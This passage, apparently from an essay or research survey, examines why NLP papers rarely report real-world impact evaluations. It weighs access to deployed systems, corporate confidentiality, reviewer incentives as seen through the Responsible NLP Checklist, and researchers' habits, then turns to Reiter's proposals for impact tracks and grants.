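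Studies of real-world effects may be rare partly because access to deployed systems is hard to get. A university team needs a partner who will put its software into use, measure the results and allow publication. The survey supports this explanation, since 32 of the 45 papers appeared in industry tracks. But access isn't enough by itself, since 112 of the 122 industry papers at EMNLP 2024 had no impact data.

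Several people from companies told Reiter that they run impact evaluations but can't publish them because their employers regard the results as confidential. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were never likely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Impact evaluation is therefore probably considerably more common than the published literature suggests, but unpublished results are little help to a hospital deciding whether to buy a system.

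Confidentiality also makes the published results look too good, because companies are especially reluctant to publish failures. University researchers reported on tailored letters that didn't help and a summary tool that saved 9%, results that a marketing department would leave out. Companies publish many case studies that claim success, but Reiter (2023) calls these marketing documents, not scientific experiments.

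Reiter writes that researchers feel pressured to publish many papers and that reviewers often care little whether an evaluation is valid. *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation* (2025), on software for documenting languages, also says there are few incentives or standards for grounding work in its real-world impact. These are the opinions of experienced people, and neither source measures how reviewers respond to an impact study.

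The closest thing to a measurement comes from the Responsible NLP Checklist, which authors fill in when they submit a paper. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analyses the checklists of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025. In the main track, 53% of the papers didn't discuss potential risks. When authors answered "no" to a question and had to explain why, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing.

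Jinnath and Zhao go too far in concluding that most authors dismiss the risks of their work. A paper on parsing may have no serious risks to discuss, and a short explanation can be a good one. But all these papers had passed review, so a blank answer about risk evidently doesn't stop a paper from being accepted. Jinnath and Zhao also cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers on a reproducibility checklist had a higher acceptance rate. Reviewers may reward thoroughness to some extent, or thorough researchers may write better papers.

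Adding another question to the checklist would probably not change much. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examines how well papers from 2018 to 2025 describe the people who annotate their data, and finds no evidence that introducing the checklist in 2022 immediately and substantially improved these descriptions.

Habit may be one reason NLP researchers rarely study real-world effects. They are used to comparing many systems on one test set, but in an impact evaluation, different systems usually have different users. Reiter (2025) suspects that the preference for metrics may be "part of the machine learning mindset". The best evidence for this is that industry teams with impressive results from real customers described those results in a few sentences and devoted most of the paper to scores on stored data. Confidentiality could also explain this, if employers allowed the teams to publish a percentage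 but not the details behind it.

Confidentiality and limited access are the best-supported reasons that studies of real-world effects are rare, but they mainly explain why academics can't run these studies and why companies don't publish them. They don't explain why so few researchers run cheaper user studies that don't require a deployed product. Incentives and habit are more plausible reasons for that, though there is less evidence for them.

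Reiter proposes that conferences create special tracks or themes for impact evaluation and that funders offer grants that require it. This would also test the explanations for why impact studies are rare. If a conference promised to publish sound impact studies whatever their results, and university teams submitted dozens, the main obstacle had been incentives. If hardly any came from outside companies, the obstacle was more likely access to places such as hospitals and schools, and funders would do better to pay them to take part.
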